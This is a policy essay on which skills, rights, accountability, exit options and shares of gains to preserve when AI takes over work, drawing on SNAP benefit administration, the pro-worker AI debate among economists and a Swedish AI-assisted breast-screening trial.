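# Which human skills, rights and responsibilities to preserve when AI takes over tasks

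## What it means to keep people in a task, and what else could be kept

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much work that only people could do a few years ago, and firms, governments and unions have to decide what happens to the people who did it. They can keep a person in the task, working alongside the AI or supervising it. Or they can hand the task over and find another way to protect what the person's presence used to secure: a skill, a legal right, somebody who answers for mistakes, a way to refuse, or a say in who benefits. Automation dates from the Industrial Revolution, but earlier computers mostly took over routines that a programmer could spell out step by step. Present AI systems can also do work that calls for judgement, where the case for keeping a person is harder to dismiss.

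### A benefit clerk's job, task by task

A clerk who decides claims for food benefits in the United States is a good running example because public records show which parts of the job machines have already taken over. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, is a federal programme that the states run. Someone has to answer applicants' questions, register the application, collect payslips, check them against other agencies' records, interview the applicant and decide whether the household qualifies. Much of this has to be repeated when the household's circumstances change or its certification expires. Each of these pieces of work is a *task*, and the *job* is the whole set of tasks. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) treats tasks as the building blocks of work and acknowledges that they can be defined broadly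 or narrowly.

*Automation* means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. *Augmentation* means that a machine helps a person do a task better, or do new ones, while the person still does the work. Both are happening in the clerk's office. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists what states had handed over to machines by early 2025. Illinois uses automation to process the periodic reports in which a household declares that nothing has changed. A state worker sees a report only if it is incomplete or does show a change. Georgia's software fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, but a worker reviews the case before the household keeps its benefits. That worker is a *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Texas's software compares cases with death records.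 If there is a perfect match and the records list the only member of a one-person household as dead, the software updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out.

Some tools are hard to classify as either automation or augmentation. Michigan's health department has an AI "case reader" that checks SNAP files for discrepancies before benefits go out. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the department could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, while the tool can scan all of them, and eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. Because staff never gave every file this extra check, the tool looks more like augmentation than automation, at least as long as staff actually make the decisions.

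States are under strong pressure to adopt such tools. A 2025 federal law requires them to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits according to how many payment errors they make, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find mistakes in applications. Stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals also add to states' work. A policy analyst told Axios that some of this extra work is going to AI instead of government employees (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

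### What the clerk's presence secures

Indiana's welfare system gives a rough measure of what can be lost when caseworkers are replaced. The state had IBM process applications remotely for two-thirds of its counties, which replaced much of the help that caseworkers used to give. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared counties using linked records on nearly 3 million recipients. It found that one year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, by 24% in cash assistance for poor families and by 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Needier people were over-represented among those who dropped out at renewal, and much of the fall in Medicaid persisted after IBM's system had gone. Indiana introduced new software, remote processing and a private contractor together, so the figures do not isolate the effect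 of removing a human from a decision, but they do suggest that caseworkers had been doing a good deal besides deciding cases.

Part of it was practice, because a clerk who decides claims all day stays good at deciding them. *Skill* here means know-how that a person acquires and keeps up by doing the work. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work through which people practise. The worker holds the skill and earns a living by it, while the agency and the public depend on it when the software fails or a case turns up that nobody designed for. If the aim is to preserve skill, the first tasks to go may be the wrong ones to lose. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop on AI and the future of work, argues that junior staff form their judgement on high-volume, rule-bound, easily checked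 tasks, and later need that judgement to catch a machine's errors. The no-change report is such a task. But the paper does not measure this effect, and a thousand reports in which nothing has changed may teach a clerk rather little.

A clerk can also listen to the claimant, who has *rights* as a citizen to learn the reasons for a decision, answer them, correct the record, and have someone reconsider. *Legibility, answerability, and refusal*, from the Canadian Science Policy Centre, calls the core of these rights "answerability", which includes being able to reach a human with the authority to change an automated outcome. Axios reports that even slightly different income figures on two benefit applications can make an eligible person lose their place on a programme. A clerk can ask which figure is right.

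*Accountability* could also be kept, meaning that a known person or organisation must explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. The agency or firm owes this to the people affected and to the wider public. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set people's hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on its staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that agency officials must ultimately be accountable, whatever the vendor or the software did. She seems right to hold the officials in charge accountable rather than the clerk at the screen, because a clerk who has to sign decisions she cannot check is easy to blame but can do little to explain them.

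When an online form has no box for a household's situation, a clerk can help the household get around the problem. *Practical exit* means a real and affordable way to refuse or leave an automated system and still get the thing done. In a market, customers may have this simply because they can switch to another bank. A SNAP claimant has to deal with one state agency, so exit has to mean another way to reach that agency, such as a counter, a telephone line or a paper form that somebody reads. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused of fraud by Michigan's unemployment agency, told States Newsroom that some recipients have no computer and may be unable to meet tight deadlines. An exit offered only on a website would not help them.

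The clerk also draws a wage, and keeping her in the job is one rough way to stop all the savings from going to the agency and its supplier. The wider idea is *distributional choice*, a decision, open to those affected, about who receives the gains of automation and who bears its losses. Workers, firms and the public all have a stake in this decision, and it belongs to none of them alone. Such a choice can be hidden in a formula. States Newsroom, citing the Brookings Institution, notes that the error rate that determines what states pay for SNAP leaves out wrongful rejections. A state could therefore tune its software to that rate and save money while the households it wrongly turned away went without benefits. Congress set the formula by statute, but claimants seem to have had little say in it.

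### Two approaches

The *augmentation approach* is the view that developers and employers should build and deploy AI mainly to work with people. Its strictest form keeps a person in every task. The *preservation approach* is the view that machines may take over tasks as long as other means protect chosen skills, rights, accountability, exit and control over distribution. This second view has no settled name, so the label is one of convenience.

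The strongest argument for keeping a person in the task is that their presence is easy to check. An inspector can confirm that a state employee interviewed the claimant and signed the decision, but it is far harder to confirm that the claimant got a fair hearing. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that a human in the loop appeals to regulators partly because that human is identifiable. It lists nine reasons a lawmaker might want one, starting with correcting errors and including giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person judged, carrying liability, taking over in an emergency, slowing the machine down and preserving a job (the "warm body" role). One person often fills several of these roles, so a clerk who really does decide may serve several of these purposes without the lawmaker having to work out beforehand which will matter, a serious advantage when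 nobody knows how the technology will develop.

The case for preservation begins with what the same clerk is actually able to do. Wu and colleagues hold that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to override the system; otherwise, approval is a formality. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist who favour augmentation, complain that in many arrangements the person in the loop is involved only at the start and end of the task.

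From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% when a human reviewer took part. The review may have prevented many false accusations, though the two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways. Even so, nearly half of the accusations involving a reviewer were false, and a rule that required only a person's presence would have counted all of those cases as protected.

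Keeping people in a task also costs money that could be spent on other things. If Michigan's SNAP staff can check only a small share of files by hand, a rule that a person must read every file in full would mean hiring many more staff or making claimants wait.

Keeping a person in a task sometimes does harm. In 2017 the American destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The display showed which station had the steering in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the mix-up. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. The captain, as the human in the loop, took the blame, while the people who designed and bought the system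 faced no known consequences. Crootof and colleagues also cite the scholar Ben Green's worry that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem respectable when an agency should not be using it at all.

Few people defend either approach in a pure form. Acemoglu and colleagues, whose programme of "pro-worker AI" is the best-known case for augmentation among economists, write that automation "is not immoral or intrinsically undesirable" and expect it to absorb many tasks that need no judgement, dexterity or grasp of context. Unger and Narayanan say that automation is sometimes good and that some people resist it out of narrow self-interest. They object to the share of AI research that goes into replacing people. On the other side, Bhorat's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* proposes a right that is less absolute than it sounds. He accepts automation where it makes renewing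 a driving licence less painful, and cites with approval the European Union's right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machines alone. But he also wants people to have the final say on decisions that materially affect them and be able to challenge automated ones, and he would require firms to try every way of saving the affected jobs before they automate.

The strict form appears mostly in laws and labour contracts, such as those of American dockworkers. SNAP has a version of it, because federal law reserves the certification interview and the final decision on eligibility for "merit system personnel", meaning civil servants whom a state hires under merit rules. After complaints that outsourcing had made enrolment more cumbersome, guidance of January 2010 extended the restriction to every task involving contact with a client, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. The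 rule has since loosened. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) confirms that other staff may screen applications and help applicants, puts the statutory requirement under review, and invites states to apply for trials in which people outside the merit system certify claims. The change does not allow machines to decide, but it shows that a rule about who must be present can be relaxed like any other rule.

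Preserving skills, rights and responsibilities without keeping people in the task also has a weakness, because each substitute needs a separate rule, a budget and somebody to enforce it. An agency that lets its clerks go would have to pay for practice sessions, staff an appeals line, name a responsible official, keep a counter open and find some other way to share the savings. It could drop any of these when money is short, and few people might notice. The disagreement is therefore partly about an empirical question, whether such protections last once the person has gone. If they tend to lapse, requiring a person to stay may be the better choice, even though the rule is clumsy. If they last, that rule costs more than protecting the same things separately.

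### The choice of cases

The discussion therefore uses cases in which somebody has already made the choice. In each, at least one of the five things was at stake, and outsiders can examine what happened to it. Medical imaging comes early because doctors there have stayed in every case, so readers can see what their presence achieves. Airline pilots and an accounting firm bear on skill; benefit claims, credit scores and dismissals on rights; driverless vehicles on accountability; customer service and cash on exit; dock work on distribution. Choosing cases with a visible outcome favours trades with regulators, courts or strong unions, which leave records, over workplaces where a machine took over a task and nobody wrote anything down. Protections probably look stronger in these cases than they are in general.

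## The proposal to build AI that raises the value of human expertise

Acemoglu and colleagues, three economists at MIT, make the fullest economic case for the augmentation approach in a paper published in February 2026 by the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution. They hope developers can build AI that makes people's knowledge worth more, which would give employers their own reasons to keep the people who have it. They do not propose any rule requiring that a person continue to do a task.

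They call such technologies *pro-worker* and define them as "technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". *Expertise* here means the know-how that a particular task requires, such as welding or translating. It earns good pay only if somebody needs the work done and few people can do it. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, largely because almost anyone can learn a guard's work in one to three days, while a controller trains for years. So a tool can help workers greatly and still not be pro-worker, if it enables so many people to do the work that the know-how is no longer scarce.

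### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training, and they work under supervision until they pass federal exams. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for them.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to follow the work and tell an untrained person what to do with the screwdriver. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for training the job no longer required, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.

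The aviation maintenance technician (AMT) Assistant needs a user who understands aircraft. The mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes. The software prompts the mechanic with questions, recommends tests and repairs, completes the regulatory paperwork and generates practice cases for training. With its help, a mechanic can take on rare and complicated faults. Novices can also use it to take on work that used to go to senior colleagues, and those colleagues may object.

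AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, first in a simulator and then with live support on the job. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the retrained mechanics face almost no competition.

Acemoglu and colleagues give unqualified approval only to Liftoff, and they admit that it may be a rare case. Much of its benefit to mechanics comes from companies launching more rockets. Without that growth, Liftoff would train people for jobs that did not exist. A developer of pro-worker AI can make new work easier to learn, but usually has little influence over whether anyone will pay for that work.

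### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology. All five raise output per hour of work, but they differ in how they affect the price of expertise and labour's share, which is the fraction of the value produced that goes to workers as pay.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share | Pro-worker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
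| Labour-augmenting: workers get better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine improves | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating: a machine takes over a task | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | Pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin | Up for entrants, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
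| New-task-creating: people have to do something they did not do before | Fibre optics, ethernet networks | Up | Up | Yes |

Making workers more productive is not enough to raise the value of their expertise. An electrician with a better cable stripper installs more cable in a day, but she earns less if the price of installation falls faster than her output rises. Fibre optics and ethernet made expertise more valuable because someone had to learn to plan, install and maintain them, and at first few people could.

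How much automation hurts workers also depends on which of their tasks it takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly because AI might do the storytelling that studios pay them for.

New tasks explain why two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of output towards zero. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Labour's share rose for the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and it tends to be higher in rich, heavily automated regions than in poor ones (60.5% of output in Northern America in 2020, against 43.4% in Northern Africa). But new work does not always demand scarce knowledge. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, where pay was low because the work did not require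 such knowledge. New work also does not always go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

The economist Joshua Gans replied to the paper in his newsletter and thinks the definition contains a paradox. Expertise is expensive because it is scarce. A tool that expands what workers can do usually makes that capability less scarce, so it is odd to require the tool to raise the capability's price as well.

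Growing demand can partly offset the competition created when more people gain a skill. Official statistics did not recognise data scientists as an occupation until 2018, but by 2024 the United States had 246,000 of them, with median pay of $113,000. Supply grew enormously and demand kept up. This offset lasts only as long as demand stays ahead of supply. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a second version of Liftoff would expose the first version's trainees to competition, but say this worries them less.

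Gans is more persuasive on education. Mass schooling did to literacy what expertise-levelling tools do to other skills. The few who could read lost their premium and nearly everyone else gained, yet nobody says schools are anti-worker. One can reply that "ambiguous" is not a condemnation and that the paper lists the benefits of levelling at some length. But the label then means something narrower than "good for workers".

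Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, and Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call them pro-worker. By their figures, the average American taxi driver or chauffeur earned 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 and 55% in 2018. Over the same period, the number of drivers rose by around 60% according to the main text, though the counts in a note (about 289,000 and 780,000) imply a rise of 170%. Even with the lower figure, drivers' combined earnings grew by roughly 30% relative to the average wage. Established drivers probably lost money while many other people found work, so whether the apps were good for workers depends on which group is considered.

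Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Do we want less automation?*, had already argued that automating some tasks can augment labour elsewhere. The oximeter, for example, took work away from the people who drew and analysed blood, but gave a new ability to the medical technician holding the device. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that even the Automator, their own worst case, would open a trade to people who now earn less in other jobs, and would make pilots more valuable by keeping planes in service. These examples make it difficult to judge whether a machine is good or bad by whether it automates, though one can still ask how the income is divided between workers and the owners of machines.

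### From tasks to wages

A simple version of the task model makes the division explicit. Suppose that producing something takes many tasks, that each contributes equally to the value of the output, and that machines do a share *I* of them. The owners of the machines receive a fraction *I* of the output's value and workers receive the rest:

labour's share = 1 − *I*

If output is *Y* and there are *L* workers, the average wage is (1 − *I*) × *Y* / *L*.

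If machines go from doing 40% of the tasks to 50%, *I* rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and labour's share of output falls from 60% to 50%. Ten workers with an output of 100 would share 60 before the change, or 6 each. If automation raises output to 110, they share 55, or 5.50 each. They get 6 each again at an output of 120, so with employment fixed, wages rise only if output grows by more than 20% (0.6 divided by 0.5 is 1.2).

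The formula also explains the table. A better cable stripper raises *Y* but doesn't change *I*, so workers keep the same fraction of a larger total. New human tasks lower *I*, but restoring workers' share can take more new tasks than they lost. If machines go from doing eight of twenty tasks to doing ten, people's share falls from 60% to 50%. If new tasks add to the old ones and all count equally, people need five new tasks to get back to 60% (fifteen out of twenty-five).

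Labour's share of value added has fallen much more in American manufacturing than in the example. Acemoglu and colleagues report that it fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. By the formula, output per worker had to rise by about 61% before average manufacturing pay rose at all. In the economy as a whole, the share fell from 58% to 52%, so output per worker had to rise by only about 12%, which 35 years of ordinary growth easily exceeds. Average pay can therefore rise while labour's share falls. But the gains were uneven, and Americans without a college education saw weak real wage growth over roughly these decades, with some outright falls.

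In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) use "productivity bandwagon" to mean the belief that higher productivity raises wages and spreads prosperity. They think history contradicts it. For example, machine spinning made yarn cheap and at first increased the demand for English handloom weavers, but then factories took over weaving too, and the weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. British wages did eventually rise, with new work on the railways, in offices and in new manufacturing industries.

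*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), a reply from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that we should judge a technology by what society gains, not by its effect on one firm or one worker. Both sides could agree that if output in the example grew by 15%, society would be 15% richer and the average worker about 4% poorer. ITIF would presumably adopt the machine. Acemoglu and colleagues might well adopt it too, since they support efficiency improvements, but they would want to know who would compensate workers for the 4% loss.

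The equal weights are the weakest part of the model, because they imply that buyers keep spending the same fraction of their money on a task however cheap machines make it. If spending shifts towards things that only people can do, labour's share falls by less than the formula predicts, and it might even rise. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* makes a similar argument, explicitly assuming that technology progresses unevenly, so that some work continues to depend on people. In the eighteenth century 80% to 90% of American workers farmed; fewer than 2% do now, and the others found work that tractors could not do.

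### Designing for collaboration

Whether AI leaves such work for people depends partly on how developers design it. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, from collaboration tools, such as chain saws and stethoscopes, which are useless or dangerous without a skilled user. They accept that automation is sometimes better, and say it would be ridiculous to collaborate with one's gearbox. James Manyika is a senior executive at Google. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a related case in "The Turing Trap", which Stanford HAI summarises.

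Autor and Manyika object to automation that takes on a whole job when it can do only part of it. In 1984 General Motors opened a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. It closed in 1992. Autor and Manyika compare such projects to jumping halfway across a canyon, which is no progress towards jumping the whole way. They argue that a machine built to replace an expert, if it fails, also tends to make a poor assistant, because nobody designed it to explain itself or to take in what the expert knows. They prefer a design like a pilot's heads-up display, a transparent screen that combines speed, pitch and direction into one picture in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot keeps flying, and so stays in practice. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst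 tyres when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems land the plane.

Unger and Narayanan describe problems that computer scientists would have to solve to build this kind of AI. One is how to make "white-box agents", which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work so that a person can step in partway through. Developers usually train and test today's systems on finished products. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, but no sketches or revisions, cannot explain how to paint one. Coding agents do better because programmers publish the whole history of their projects. Unger and Narayanan suggest that without open-source software, developers might have trained coding agents to produce finished programs that no human could read. Those agents would have replaced programmers, who now feel that AI amplifies their abilities.

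Speed is another problem. People can delegate work to a colleague who leaves the room for twenty minutes to think about each question, but they cannot have a conversation with him. Users today can choose between a chatbot that answers quickly but superficially and an agent that works thoroughly but breaks their concentration. Unger and Narayanan also want people to be able to steer an agent continually while it works, which current coding agents allow only in a primitive form. These are research proposals, and it is not yet known whether agents with these features could compete with agents that simply finish the job.

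### Records of augmented work as training data

A serious problem with all of these designs is that a worker leaves a record of her judgement whenever she corrects an AI's draft, rejects a suggestion or explains why a case is unusual. If the employer or the AI company keeps these records, it can use them to train a version that needs less correcting and, before long, fewer people to correct it. That weakens her bargaining position, even though the tool helped her while she was using it. Telling developers to build models that only assist would not solve this, because the same ability can be used to assist workers or to replace them, and the employer decides how to organise the work.

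Companies already collect such material. Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" to record how people in different occupations do their work. They name Mercor, which specialises in this, and Meta, which they accuse of studying its own employees to replace them. They acknowledge that white-box agents would need the same records.

The difficulty also applies to Acemoglu and colleagues' best real example. Schneider Electric, which supplies electrical equipment and services, built an Electrician's Assistant that diagnoses faults in machinery. Engineers with graduate degrees used to read factories' sensor data and help requests, write maintenance reports and translate them for clients. The company trained the tool on those documents, and it now drafts the reports. Engineers edit the drafts, and reportedly spend half as long on reports as before. Acemoglu and colleagues expect demand for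 engineers and electricians to rise, though they have no wage data. An engineer could fairly object that the company used her old reports to automate half of her report-writing.

Acemoglu and colleagues call this danger "expertise theft" and want the law to give workers some ownership of their know-how. In a July 2026 essay, Acemoglu also proposes a market where experts could create and sell high-quality data, according to the Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). That would be better than nothing, but one electrician who withholds her notes changes little if five hundred colleagues sell theirs. Workers would probably have more leverage if they held the right jointly, for example through a union. Even then, the payment would go to existing experts, and the apprentices who might have followed them would get nothing.

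### Market failures and nine policies

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms might not want pro-worker tools, even if the tools make workers more productive. The most interesting concerns *rents*, meaning pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm produces 100 and its workers, who are hard to replace, take 30, leaving 70 for shareholders. A machine that lowers output to 95 but lets the firm cut pay to 15 would leave shareholders 80, so the firm buys it, even though society is worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn high rents. In firms with hostile labour relations, managers may also automate to weaken the union.

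On the developers' side, the large AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups build what the large companies will buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology. For much of the field, the highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to invest in AI that helps electricians.

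These reasons are plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues say that their evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist of how AI investment is distributed. In the Hamilton Project version, they write that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI, but in the working paper's abstract they write that these failures "may lead to underinvestment". In the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu says of new task creation that "this is not the direction that AI is going", and Autor asks only for "steering it modestly".

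Gans thinks the argument should have started here. Economists support action against fossil fuels because they can show that the market price leaves out the cost of pollution, and he does not see what the equivalent is for AI. Persuasion's *AI Will Create Work, Not Decimate It* adds that entrepreneurs look for new ways to combine people and machines as well as ways to replace people. Unger and Narayanan, on the other side of the debate, offer some support for this. They report that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after automation disappointed them, and they favour a market-driven, bottom-up way of steering AI.

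The argument about rents seems to answer Gans, since it describes a private gain with no matching social gain. But it applies to every kind of automation, and it doesn't show how many good collaborative tools are missing as a result.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine varied policies. They would begin with health care and education, where government already accounts for 43% and 92% of American spending, respectively. They point out that a federal law of 2009 used payments and penalties to take electronic health records from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them within a decade. Government would need its own AI experts to use this spending power well. It could also fund research into how people and AI work together, and run prize competitions for useful tools. They argue that the tax code should stop favouring software over employees, and that antitrust authorities should make room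 for companies with other business models. Workers should have legal protection for their expertise and more say over AI at work, including through safety rules that limit surveillance. Finally, states should loosen licensing rules so that, for example, nurse practitioners with AI tools can do more of what doctors do.

Gans calls this a laundry list. Some items match a diagnosis. Antitrust addresses the dominance of a few developers, and worker voice might restrain managers who automate to get rid of rents. Licensing is harder to fit in. Letting nurse practitioners do doctors' work is expertise-levelling, which the paper classes as ambiguous, and Gans notes that doctors would not regard it as pro-worker at all. It may be an excellent policy for patients, but for reasons that have little to do with making expertise scarcer or more expensive. The health-records law shows that government can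 get hospitals to buy technology quickly, but not that it can pick technology that makes doctors' and nurses' judgement more valuable.

### Whether AI is better at collaborating than at automating

The policies rest on an empirical claim by Acemoglu and colleagues, who expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert work. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless nearly all the time because nobody is checking it, while a collaboration tool such as a stethoscope can be useful without being perfect. AI's ability to improvise makes it less reliable than ordinary software when left unsupervised, but more helpful as an adviser.

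A tool that is too unreliable to do an expert's job well can still replace her if someone other than the buyer suffers from its mistakes, so the premise about flawlessness is too strong. Michigan's unemployment agency could tolerate a fraud system that was nearly always wrong because the harm fell on the people it falsely accused. Autor and Manyika give self-checkout tills and airlines' automated phone lines as examples of automation that performs no better than people.

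AI's reliability also changes over time. One of the paper's examples of AI failing on its own comes from a 2025 newspaper report about a vending machine that gave away PlayStations and stocked live fish. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves consider it likely that AI will automate many core roles in customer service, marketing, driving, translation, coding and medical diagnosis, even though they see collaboration as its main strength.

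AI research is a good source of evidence from the second half of 2026 because AI researchers have the newest tools and know how to use them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents were given open-ended research to do. The agents produced papers, which were reviewed by researchers who had written the original papers behind the case studies. Experts still judged the work, but any such test would need them to, however good the agents were.

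*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran experiments to improve two commercial systems. In one system, more than 150 rounds of experiments showed that a conflict between two goals was built into the model and that tuning could not remove it. A human then designed a separate processing step to get around the problem. According to the paper, the agent could never have proposed this solution. The paper concludes that such agents replace "the researcher's weekends" but not the researcher.

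Neither example looks much like the continual exchange that Unger and Narayanan have in mind, because the agent does a large block of work between exchanges with the person. In programming, where adoption has gone furthest, they say that many people have moved from writing code to supervising agents that write it, and that these people report overload, burnout and a loss of the absorption that drew them to the work. People are still involved, but for those who enjoyed the tasks that agents have taken over, those tasks are effectively automated.

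Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because deployment depends on much besides capability. He still thinks people should take the prospect of self-improving AI seriously, and he expects future jobs to be radically different. In a July 2026 essay, as 虎嗅网 presents it, Acemoglu predicts that AI will be able to completely replace less than 5% of work within ten years, and says that several studies have found no marked productivity gain in firms that adopted AI. He compares AI with speech recognition, where the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing out of it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and incompatible software.

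The comparison with speech recognition weakens both sides' arguments, since the same obstacles would hold back a good collaborative tool. Small productivity gains don't mean wages are safe. In the task model, workers do worst with a machine that takes over a tenth of the tasks and barely raises output, because labour's share of income falls with hardly any growth to make up for it.

A forecast of total employment is also a poor guide to the prospects of people starting their careers, because firms could keep nearly all their experienced staff but stop hiring beginners. Autor and Manyika warn that when AI does the tasks that used to go to research assistants and surgical residents, the chance to learn by doing them disappears. A junior researcher might once have learned from a chore like the 150 rounds of experiments. The hope behind the AMT Assistant is that a good tool will instead help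 beginners become experts sooner, which would make them more worth hiring. Entry-level hiring in the occupations that use AI most should therefore give early evidence of which is happening. Translation is a modest warning, since the number of professional translators in the United States has fallen slightly and forecasters expect it to fall further.

Collaborative tools already in use also provide some limited evidence. Almost 80% of American patent examiners had tried an AI search feature by June 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool pro-worker only tentatively, because it may only speed up existing work. Their best-measured case comes from a Chinese delivery platform, where couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got worse reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that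 turned their text into speech and customers' speech into text. Their reviews became as good as those of other couriers, and their performance became better. The chatbot clearly helped these workers, but other couriers could already speak to customers, so under the paper's own scheme this looks like expertise-levelling. The paper calls that category ambiguous, so the fact that it contains the clearest success on record somewhat supports Gans.

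### Which protections the proposal offers

The proposal directly protects only skill among the five things that a person's presence can secure, and it focuses more on raising the value of a skill than on ensuring that people keep it up. A skill can become more valuable while fewer people maintain it. For example, a few experts might earn very high pay because nobody was training successors. The heads-up display is a better model in this respect because it keeps pilots practising whatever happens to their wages.

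The proposal supports rights and accountability at most indirectly. A benefit clerk with a white-box agent could see why it had flagged a claim and tell the claimant, but the proposal doesn't require the agency to give reasons or to name an official who will correct a mistake. The clerk might become better paid and harder to replace while using the tool to reduce the payment errors that cost her state money, which do not include wrongful refusals. Scarce knowledge also gives a worker a practical exit from a bad employer, but it doesn't help a claimant who cannot get past the website.

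The proposal addresses the distribution of gains mainly through wages. Two of its policies, a greater say for workers and ownership of their expertise, would give some direct control over the gains to people who have a job or know something a company wants to record. Customers, claimants and the unemployed would benefit only if prices fell or service improved.

Good design alone does not give workers security, even when they are employed. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners at a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest through their work orders and checks the results by camera. They compare it with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. They suspect that the two use similar technology and differ in what the employer wants. They cannot say with confidence whether employers will eventually find it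 more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

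## Medical imaging: doctors kept in every case

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to do more good by assisting experts than by replacing them. Medical imaging is a good field for testing this, because a biopsy or later diagnosis often shows whether a reading was correct. Researchers have also measured whether doctors who stay involved keep their skills.

Doctors do not look at every medical image, so for at least some images, keeping a doctor in every case is a choice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the pictures. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, which met the American regulator's targets for approval.

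### The Swedish screening trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and even two readers miss some cancers. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and doing fewer second readings would save them work. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either AI-supported reading or the usual two readers. Women could decline at their scan and still get the usual reading, but only 172 did.

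*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) describes the procedure. A commercial program gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to finish their own reading before turning on the program's marks around suspicious spots. The program also flagged the riskiest scans, about 1% of the total. Radiologists were supposed to call those women back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they always made the decision.

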